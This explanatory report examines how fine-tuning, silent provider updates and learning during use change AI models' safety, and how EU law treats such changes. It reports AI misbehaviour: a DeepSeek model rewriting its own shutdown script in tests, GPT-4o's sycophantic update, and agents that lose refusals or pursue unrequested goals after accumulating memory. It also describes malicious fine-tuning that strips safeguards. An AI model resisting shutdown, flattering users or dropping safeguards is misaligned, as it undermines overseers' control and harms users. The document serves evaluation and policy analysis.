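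One recipe trained the model RoBERTa-large on 2,000 examples. Most of its 59 runs scored about 97%, but 12 failed, and several of those did little better than guessing. Almost none scored near the average of 88.4%. The average was misleading for many other recipes too. Of the 27 recipes that averaged above the 70% bar, 15 failed in more than one run in ten.

A procedure that worked on one dataset could also fail on another. BERT-base never failed in 59 runs on the original questions. Choi and colleagues applied the same procedure to dialogues, where 20 of 29 runs failed, and to summaries, where 5 of 29 failed.

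Publishers seldom warn users about this. In a survey of 300 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, Choi and colleagues found three whose documentation gave results from more than one run, and none that reported how often runs failed. A user can't work this out from one good model. If N independent runs all succeed, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 90% confidence, is

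U = 1 − 0.1^(1/N)

For one run, U is 90%. For five it is 37%, and it takes 22 successes in a row to bring it below 10%.

These experiments measured accuracy on a simple task, mostly with small models, so their failure rates don't carry over to refusals or honesty. The formula, however, applies to any test with a pass mark. A provider that fine-tunes a model separately for each customer and tests the safety of only one of those models learns very little about the rest. Some fine-tuned models are themselves safeguards, such as classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. A failed fine-tuning run could produce a filter that flags nothing, and an operator could easily assume there were no harmful requests.

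### A provider's service and downloaded weights

When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's service, the provider holds both the training data and the resulting weights. It can reject a harmful data set, test the new version before the customer uses it, keep its own filters in place, watch for abuse and close the customer's account.

These controls have limits. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that customers can override safety training through fine-tuning services as well. Screening is weakest against harmless data that happens to make the model refuse less, because such data contains nothing to reject. Testing the fine-tuned model is a better check, if the provider tests each new version and covers more than the customer's task.

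With open weights, the developer can do none of this. It doesn't see the data or the modified model, and its filters run only on its own servers. Losing those filters can have a large effect. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails, and in 12% with filters active. The unfiltered result is the relevant one for anyone who runs downloaded weights without adding filters, even before any fine-tuning.

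The developer can't correct a mistake in copies people have already downloaded either. It can publish a safer version, but people who prefer the old one can keep it. Tse and colleagues, who work at Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, point out that a company can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse that decision.

People who might misuse an open model can be divided into four groups, from ordinary users who don't change the weights to organisations with resources like a developer's. Fine-tuning the largest models still takes considerable computing power and expertise, so most people can't do it. But a skilled team has to remove the safeguards only once. It can then publish the altered version for ordinary users to download, which makes the average user's skill a poor guide to the risk.

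Open release also has benefits that a fine-tuning service cannot fully match. Outsiders can examine the weights, hospitals can keep patient data on their own machines, and security teams can adapt a model to their own systems. Several developers now try to keep these benefits while delaying publication of the weights, which they can't undo. Z.AI first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners, then offered it as a hosted service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. DeepSeek adopted a policy on 3 December 2026 that requires separate approvals for hosted service and open release. But *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight AI, found that safety practices differ widely between developers and between jurisdictions.

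### Fine-tuning for harm before release

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can alter them as outsiders might and evaluate the result. Wallace and colleagues did this with gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI released it in August 2025, and called the method *malicious fine-tuning*. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, and kept the resulting weights private.

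| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Practice with web browsing, and specialist data | 264 hacking challenges |
| Effect | Large on some tests, mostly from ending refusals and adding browsing | Slight, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3, OpenAI's closed model | One point better on one of four internal tests and worse on the other three; about equal on four outside tests | Never better |
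| Compared with people | Above experts on written questions, below them at finding errors in laboratory protocols | No expert baseline; failed every simulated network attack unless given hints |

OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" in both subjects. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either subject. OpenAI also based its decision to release the model on a comparison with other open models. On most of the biology tests, an existing open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. On the outside tests, the fine-tuned version averaged about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, so the real difference was probably smaller.

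The cyber result fits the earlier account of fine-tuning. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. The model had already had extensive training as an agent, and most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. Training on a few hundred more challenges did little to fix these.

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons their test could understate what an attacker might achieve. Their data had gaps, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and their scaffolds were simple. An attacker might also train the model on large amounts of biological text, including the kind that OpenAI had filtered out, instead of only having it practise on tasks.

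Repeated attempts can also raise a model's success rate. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of professional-level hacking challenges if it had 367 tries at each. They thought needing so many tries would deter an attacker who had to stay unnoticed on a live system, but might be feasible for one searching public code for flaws. The released weights will still be available when running the model that many times costs less.

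Malicious fine-tuning reveals much of the ability that other tests miss in an open model, but testers can only guess at what later data, methods and scaffolds will add. Tse and colleagues are therefore too generous when they describe tests of this kind as giving tighter upper bounds on what outsiders can extract from a model. Such tests are still a far better basis for a decision than tests of a version that refuses to answer.

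The test covered two subjects and one kind of attacker. OpenAI left out AI self-improvement because it judged the model far from "High" in that area. The study also did not check for misbehaviour that might emerge when well-meaning users fine-tune the model, as in Betley's experiment. No developer could fine-tune on every data set users might choose, but it could try a sample of common ones.

Comparing each release with existing open models can also miss a cumulative increase. If five developers in turn each release a model that scores 4 points above the best open model available, each can say that it added little, but together they have raised the top score by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and recommend judging the absolute level of risk as well. Tse and colleagues would also set the danger level lower for open models than for hosted ones, because open models won't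 have filters and account closures to reduce part of the risk.

Experts outside the companies also support testing after hostile fine-tuning. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends it for models that could help design dangerous biological sequences.

### Can safeguards survive fine-tuning?

A safeguard that outsiders could not remove would make the worst case much less worrying. One approach is to train the model so that undoing its safeguards takes almost as much effort as training it again. According to Tse and colleagues, these methods are promising, but developers have not yet made them robust. Fine-tuning or other edits to the weights can usually defeat the safeguards in use today.

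Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes one method that lowered a model's score on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and largely preserved its general ability. But Tse and colleagues report that unlearning tends to hide knowledge rather than erase it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has brought it back. They also warn that common ways of testing such defences can make them look more durable than they are.

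The best results so far come from filtering dangerous material out of the data before the first training run. In the studies that Tse and colleagues cite, models trained on filtered data resisted hostile fine-tuning far better than models whose developers added protection afterwards, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. One would expect this if fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model has already learned, because an attacker would have to find the missing material and train the model on it.

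OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and also roughly halved the amount of data from several biology-related sources. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similarly capable OpenAI model trained without the halving, after training both to stop refusing. They found no sign that gpt-oss was weaker in biology. But halving a source still leaves a model plenty to learn from, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of removing dangerous material altogether.

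Filtering training data has other limits. A developer can't apply it to a model already trained, and a user can supply the missing information through a search tool or a document. Filtering probably helps least in cybersecurity, where attackers need much the same skills as other programmers.

### Who should be responsible for the changes?

Williams and colleagues compare three policies. A government could give downstream modifiers duties such as testing a modified model for new dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents. It could require the original developer to prevent dangerous modifications, for example by restricting what customers may change. Or it could add no regulation and rely on guidance and existing liability law.

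Modifiers know what they changed and why, but they are numerous, range from individuals to large companies, and often lack the information about the original model needed for a proper test. The original developers have more money and expertise, but they can't foresee every use, and strict duties might lead them to forbid harmless changes. Relying on liability law keeps regulation narrow, but it works mainly after harm has occurred and gives little protection against a modifier whom nobody can identify. Technical tracing may not help, since *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that fine-tuning can weaken or remove watermarks in a model's weights.

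Williams and colleagues conclude that it will be necessary to regulate original developers, and that governments should be ready to add duties for a limited group of modifiers who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. That group is hard to define. European guidance mainly looks at how much computation the modification uses, with a threshold of about a third of the amount used in the original training. Fine-tuning a model on ten harmful examples uses far less than that. A rule based on what the modified model can do, or on whether its safeguards still work, would fit the evidence better, but someone would have to test the model to find out whether the rule applied.

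In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) proposes the simpler principle that responsibility should lie with those best able to prevent harm. The committee objects that large developers can too easily pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Under this principle, the provider of a hosted fine-tuning service would be responsible, because it can inspect both the data and the result. For open weights, the developer would be responsible before release. Afterwards, responsibility would fall on whoever modifies the model and, to some extent, on the sites that host modified copies.

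A second parliamentary committee addressed irreversible model releases in November 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the British framework for AI safety, and the eighth is a lack of safeguards for such releases. The committee calls for stronger safeguards. It also wants to close related gaps, including a lack of safety evidence before release, of powers to restrict or halt deployment, and of adequate redress. It suggests that Britain may also need a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

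A power to halt deployment can stop a company from serving a model, but it can't retrieve open weights that people have already downloaded. Of the related measures, only a requirement for evidence before release acts in time, and for an open model that evidence would need to include tests after hostile fine-tuning. Britain would also struggle to enforce such a requirement alone. The committee observes that most of the leading models, open and closed, come from American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction, and that Chinese developers in particular are releasing more and more open weights.

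## What happens when a provider updates a deployed system, or the system learns in use?

A provider that hosts a model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once. The change can correct a fault or introduce one, and the product usually keeps the same name, so customers may rely on test results for a system they are no longer using.

### What can change behind the same name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists what a provider can change. The provider can train the model's weights further, or *quantise* them (store them less precisely) so that the model costs less to run. Without changing the weights, it can also rewrite the system prompt, adjust the filters, change the tools, shorten the model's reasoning or send some requests to a different model. A company's chatbot may run a different version of the model from its API, the interface through which other software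 calls the model.

Some changes are accidents. In August and early September 2025, Claude users began to report worse answers, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) attributes to three separate bugs. Anthropic's status page entry *Model output quality* (2025) shows that the company had countermeasures in place by 12 September. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) notes that the bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. It also mentions three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on X.

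### Fixed snapshots and moving aliases

A dated snapshot, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, refers to one version of a model until the provider retires it. An *alias* is a name that the provider can point at a newer version. The alias deepseek-chat has been available since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases under that name in nineteen months. Google moves its "latest" aliases to each new release, according to *Version Drift* in the newsletter tairc.

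One advantage of aliases is that customers get improvements without doing anything. Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro twice while researchers were building a test of whether models try to persuade people of harmful things. According to *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), the last version tried this about 50 percentage points less often than earlier ones on topics such as committing violence. If customers had been able to stay on an early version, those who did would have kept the worse behaviour.

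Snapshots make a release test easier to rely on, but only if the test report names the snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall checked the public documentation of nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

| Practice | Providers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or versioned names in its API | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents snapshots that customers can stay on | 5 |
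| Lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested for safety | 1 |
| Lets outsiders verify that it serves the model it tested | 0 |

OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without saying which dated snapshots these were. Only Anthropic names the snapshot, and only partly, because some of its dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal versions. None of the seven providers that also run a chatbot disclose which snapshot the chatbot uses. One person did the scoring, though a co-author checked the evidence.

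Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a content hash, a code calculated from the version's files that changes if the files change. An evaluator can record the hash and return to the same version later. The customer still has to trust that Replicate runs the version whose hash it displays.

Even a fixed snapshot can behave differently if the provider changes the software around it. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a model with a fixed identifier reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June. When the researchers tried to recreate that condition in August, the model reasoned in every run. This can matter for safety, since Kaplan's experiment with medical advice gave different results with reasoning on and off.

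When a deployed model's behavior changes, the cause is often unclear. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment on the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 that found a clear effect in May 2026 but not in any of eight identical runs in June. The paper concludes that OpenAI must have updated the model without announcing it, but a change in the serving software could also explain the result.

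### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI retrained GPT-4o several times after its launch in May 2024 without changing its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one update that unintentionally made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

The sycophancy came from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which reward signals score the model's answers. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

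OpenAI tested the new version before release. Its automated evaluations of skills and behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over those impressions and released the update.

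The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI re-tested the model after changing it, but the re-test missed the fault. The user trial was also poorly suited to finding it, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had just trained the model to earn better ratings, so the model's tendency to please users would raise its score in the trial.

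OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative. The new tests should catch the same fault if it returns. Acting on testers' impressions may be more useful against faults that nobody has thought to measure, although it is harder to do consistently.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

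Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programming with its Claude models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that users complained for six weeks in spring 2026 that the tool had got worse, although the model weights had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product.

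| | Reasoning effort | Reasoning history | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 March | 26 March | 16 April |
| Purpose | Shorter waits | Cheaper and faster return to idle sessions | Less wordy output |
| Change | Default effort went from high to medium | Software discarded old reasoning after an idle hour, and a bug repeated this at every later turn | New limits of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers |
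| Internal checks | Slightly lower quality, much shorter waits | No fault found in code reviews, automated tests or staff use | No decline found in several weeks of testing |
| Effect | Users found the tool less intelligent | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | A 3% drop on one evaluation |
| End | 7 April, after 34 days | 10 April, after 15 days | 20 April, after 4 days |

In the notation of the first section, Anthropic changed c, t and p but not w. A rule that required new tests only when the weights changed would not have applied to any of the three changes.

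Anthropic knew about the lower effort setting and had judged the loss of quality acceptable, but its customers disagreed. The other two faults were harder to find. The history bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated internal experiments made it difficult to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to identify and confirm the cause. The three changes also affected different users at different times, so the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation.

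The prompt change shows that testing can miss a small decline. Anthropic found the decline only after removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Suppose this means three percentage points and the model normally solves 80% of tasks. Two independent runs would then need about 1,400 tasks each for the drop to exceed two standard errors. Running the same tasks under both prompts reduces that number, but a suite of a hundred tasks could still easily miss the decline.

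Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, release risky changes gradually and have more of its staff use the public version. It says users' reports allowed it to find the faults. Users are much less likely to report an improvement. If an update made Claude Code better at breaking into computers, most programmers would not notice, and those who did would have little reason to complain.

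### Tracking models from outside

Researchers have tracked hosted models for several years. The best-known early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4. The paper's first version reported that the share of prime numbers GPT-4 identified correctly fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* recounts how this result led to headlines about ChatGPT getting stupider.

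The reply *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that the test used only prime numbers. The reply also tried composite numbers, and the March version called nearly all of them prime while the June version called nearly all of them composite. Neither version was actually working out whether a number was prime. The reply argued that a model's behaviour can change in this way without any loss of capability.

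Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers to their test, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the June version. The March version got about 70% of the composite numbers right, probably because many of them had small factors, and the reply had excluded such numbers. The June version no longer worked step by step when told to, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour changed, but weak evidence that it lost ability. It also compared two snapshots that OpenAI had labelled as different, so it did not reveal a hidden update.

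More recent work has found that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 20-turn conversations, and graded how ChatGPT responded. When they tested the same GPT-5 alias twice, two months apart, the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour reversed.

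Researchers compared ChatGPT with the API aliases that OpenAI provides for studying it. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat product, while GPT-5 showed somewhat less through the API. Most researchers test through the API because it is cheaper, so their results may not describe what the public uses.

Deployed systems often change in steps. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same political questions to several chatbots every day for a month. Most chatbots' scores moved only slightly further from their earlier answers as the days passed, but Mistral's kept moving away, mostly because of one change to its system in the middle of the month.

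### How reliably can outsiders detect a change?

A single changed answer is weak evidence that a system has changed, because a model's answers vary by chance. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced infrastructure change may be the cause, but a single failure could also be due to chance.

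*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats detecting a change as a standard statistical problem. An evaluator collects answers to the same prompts on two occasions and tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Such a test can raise a false alarm or miss a real change. The AUC, a common summary of both errors, is the probability that a changed model gets a higher alarm score than an unchanged one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

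Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used the next-token probabilities that some APIs report to detect changes in models. They sent the letter "x" repeatedly and compared the average log probabilities for the first token of the reply. On 290 altered versions of five small models, the method had an AUC of 0.915 and could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23% of the endpoints (separately hosted versions of models) they could reach through the gateway OpenRouter reported these probabilities.

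In 2026 Chauvin and colleagues published a method for detecting changes to a model using only the text of its answers. It uses *border inputs*, prompts for which the two most probable first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, where a model should always pick its most probable token, an ordinary prompt gives the same first token each time, while a border input sometimes gives one of the tied tokens and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, so the model then returns only one of them.

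The error rate depends on the number of samples. If an unchanged model picks each of two tokens half the time, three new samples will all show the same token with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, which would look like a change. With ten samples, the probability falls to 0.2%. To keep costs down, the researchers took three samples for each of five inputs and averaged the differences. This gave an AUC of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year.

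An hourly test with a false-alarm rate of 5% would raise about 440 alarms a year on a model that never changed. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) therefore flagged only very large shifts, at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average. They found 37 across 189 endpoints in more than four months, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a change, so nobody knows how many were real or how many smaller changes the threshold missed. The 2026 method found 8 lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had replaced one Mistral model with a larger one.

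Substitution is harder to detect when a provider sends only some requests to another model, rather than all of them. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports a test that used 200 queries and had a false-alarm rate below 10%. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the test detected it between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and prompts.

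A tester also has to decide what counts as a change. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) tests whether a different model has taken over mid-conversation, with false alarms in 2% to 7% of honest sessions. A likelihood-based version of its test also raised an alarm in every session where only the temperature setting had changed. Those alarms would be useful to someone checking the exact configuration, but a nuisance to someone who only wants to know which model is answering.

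None of these methods shows whether a change is dangerous, but an evaluator can use them to decide when to run a more expensive test, such as Kaplan's for shifts in a model's tendencies. Kaplan first compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model to measure how much they differ by chance, then compares the model's answers before and after a change. His test can reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven traits did not change even though individual traits did. An evaluator therefore has to know which traits to measure, which was also OpenAI's problem with sycophancy.

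Providers can also make outside checks harder. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes single-token checks more expensive. According to Abraham and Bucknall, six of the nine providers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way.

### Systems that learn in use

A provider can test an ordinary update before releasing it, but a system that learns in use also changes between releases. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes such learning from extra computation spent on a single answer, which usually leaves the system unchanged. What a system learns can accumulate in its memory, in tools and procedures it writes for itself, or in its weights.

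Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe the process with a formula:

θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the agent's state before task i, including its model, memory, tools and way of working. τᵢ is the record of what it did, and rᵢ is the feedback it received. A release test covers only θ₀. Since users give the agent different tasks and feedback, each user will soon have a different agent, and the provider will no longer have a single current version to test.

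Memory is already widely used. ChatGPT can recall details from earlier conversations, and OpenAI has seen cases in which this made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Some agents save tools and procedures for later tasks, but most of the safety evidence on this comes from research systems. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) reported that the leading companies' models did not update their weights while serving users. Companies instead collect feedback and train later versions on it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

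Memory alone can weaken safeguards. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a standard set of software problems three times and save the strategies it learned, without changing the model's weights. The agent refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code before it had any memories and 54.4% afterwards. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so more than half of the requests it no longer refused still did not lead to a successful attack.

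An agent can become less safe even when its memories contain nothing harmful. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents in a simulated household stored experience only from harmless tasks, and the researchers tested their safety every 20 steps. Attacks succeeded much more often after the first few rounds of learning, and no model returned to its original level of safety. This is probably because the stored examples all show tasks being completed, which makes the agent more inclined to complete the next one.

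An agent can also learn the wrong goal from its memories. Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models invented records of past cases and customer feedback. For example, a service agent whose records linked refunds with high ratings might offer a refund that nobody had requested. Several top models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the pattern in the records against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. The researchers designed the records to encourage this, so the figure does not measure how often it happens in practice.

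Agents built on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 created and reused tools with possible security flaws in over 76% of cases. When they searched for tools online, they failed to reject malicious ones nearly 93% of the time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Safety declined more gradually when models updated their own weights. Shao and colleagues trained two small models for 200 steps on problems the models had generated themselves, and safety scores fell gradually over the whole run. If larger systems behave similarly, an agent with memory needs testing soon after people start using it, while one that updates its weights needs testing for as long as it keeps learning. Memory is also easier to correct than weights. Oxford AIGI points out that a provider can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

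### How could anyone test a system that keeps changing?

A provider could test agents after they have accumulated experience, as these experiments did, by copying a random sample of its customers' agents, with their permission, and testing the copies. As with fine-tuning runs, 22 passes in a row would give 90% confidence that fewer than one in ten of the customers' agents would fail. The result would be valid only for the day the sample was taken. Testing copies also avoids a problem that Oxford AIGI raises, in which a system learns from its evaluations how to pass them.

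tairc recommends combining a fixed set of questions, which shows whether known behaviour has changed, with a set that is updated to cover new uses and recent failures. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that evidence of improved capability does not show whether a system is safe unless the evaluation also measures the relevant safety properties.

Oxford AIGI proposes several measures for systems that update their weights, including a *drift bound*, a maximum distance from the tested version. The provider could run a new evaluation whenever the system exceeds it. Medical regulators can similarly approve some changes to a device in advance. The distance is difficult to choose because refusals can disappear with barely any change to the weights. The bound would therefore have to be based on behaviour, and it would cover only the behaviour that someone has chosen to test.

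The provider could also log what the system learned, which would help investigators after an incident. Keeping the parts responsible for safety separate from the parts that learn would be valuable too, but in today's models the same weights hold both skills and safety training. Oxford AIGI's most ambitious suggestion is to identify the internal mechanisms that produce refusals and check after each batch of updates that they still work. Current methods for studying those mechanisms rely on the model staying the same, and researchers don't yet have mature ways to track the mechanisms while a model learns.

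## When does European law require a changed model to be assessed again?

The European Union's AI Act has two sets of rules on when a change requires reassessment. One covers *high-risk AI systems*, such as software that ranks job applicants, and the other covers *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, meaning the most capable models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A change that requires a full reassessment under one set can require nothing under the other. The Act has no separate rules for agents. The European Commission explains that an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as a system, so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply to it.

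### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

An AI system is high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs outside certification under the safety laws listed in Annex I. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider must carry out a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, which include risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

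The provider must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*. Under the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of that part of the Act, a change is substantial if it meets three conditions:

1. It happens after the system has gone on the market or into service.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
3. It affects the system's compliance with the requirements, or it changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

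The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider could therefore change it just by advertising the same software for a new use.

It is harder to say when a change "affects" compliance. Recital 128, in the Act's preamble, is broader than the definition because it includes any change that *may* affect compliance, such as a new operating system. Under either wording, a provider may have to do some testing just to find out whether the law requires a reassessment, because it often can't tell otherwise whether an update has altered a system's accuracy or bias.

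Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, tries out the definition on a retailer that has bought software for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs. (The paper belongs to a series by the think tank CERRE that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.) If the retailer also uses the software to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. Other cases are less clear:

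- The retailer uses the software for all its vacancies.
- It retrains the model on the past year's applications, which slightly shifts accuracy between demographic groups.
- It lowers the cut-off for the shortlist in the vendor's own settings menu.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one.

Schnurr leaves these open, because much depends on what was foreseen in the initial assessment. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question. Its older guide to EU product law, the Blue Guide, treats software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. Under the guide, a manufacturer reassessing a modified product needn't repeat tests on aspects the modification didn't affect.

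The definition also applies to one system at a time. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the score to set how sensitive its alarms are after surgery. The vendor of the scoring system recalibrates it under a plan that its conformity assessment already covers. A given score now means something slightly different, so the alarms may become less reliable, even though nobody has changed the alarm system and neither vendor has made a substantial modification.

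### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its website, requires the new assessment even if the modified system stays with its current user. But changes to a system that continues to learn in use don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them at the start and described them in the technical documentation. For example, hiring software could keep adjusting to recruiters' feedback as long as its error rates stayed within the limits in that documentation. Providers can plan ordinary updates in a similar way, since the definition of a substantial modification covers only changes they did not foresee.

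A provider can therefore choose how much to assess at the outset. A broader assessment takes more work, but it allows more later updates without a new assessment and leaves less work to whoever changes the system afterwards.

The exception depends on how well the provider can predict what a planned change will do. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, running the same fine-tuning recipe again sometimes produced a model that failed, so a plan that describes only the retraining procedure doesn't determine how well the retrained system will work. Choi and colleagues propose adding a *recipe card* to a model's documentation. The card lists the score a model must reach, the acceptable failure rate and who chose these figures. It also gives the number of training runs the developer made, including discarded ones, and how many fell short of the required score. A provider could include such a card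 in its conformity assessment and still test each retrained version before using it.

Small updates can also add up. Schnurr suggests the Commission could require a periodic check on whether a series of minor changes amounts to a substantial modification, but notes that this would raise compliance costs.

### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a company can take over the provider's duties in three ways. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit with a website on the Act, explains that one way is to put the company's own name or trademark on a high-risk system. The others are to substantially modify a high-risk system, or to change the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A firm that builds a CV-ranking tool on top of a general-purpose chatbot changes the chatbot's purpose in this way without altering the chatbot itself.

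The rule is hard to apply when nobody decides on a new purpose. Suppose a company gives all its staff a chatbot, and the personnel department gradually starts using it to summarise CVs and compare candidates. Schnurr finds it unclear whether the company has become the provider of a high-risk system. Responsibility is even less clear if an agent with access to the company's files starts doing such work without being asked.

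Once a new provider takes over a system, the original one is no longer that system's provider but must help with the new assessment. A 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2026), states this explicitly. The original provider must supply technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, and authorities can fine it if it doesn't. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. According to Schnurr, the Act doesn't appear to require the company that made the change to tell the original provider about it.

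### From December 2027, and only for some systems

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It did not change the definition of substantial modification, but it postponed the rules for high-risk systems, most of which would have applied from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. The Act has therefore not yet required anyone to repeat a conformity assessment.

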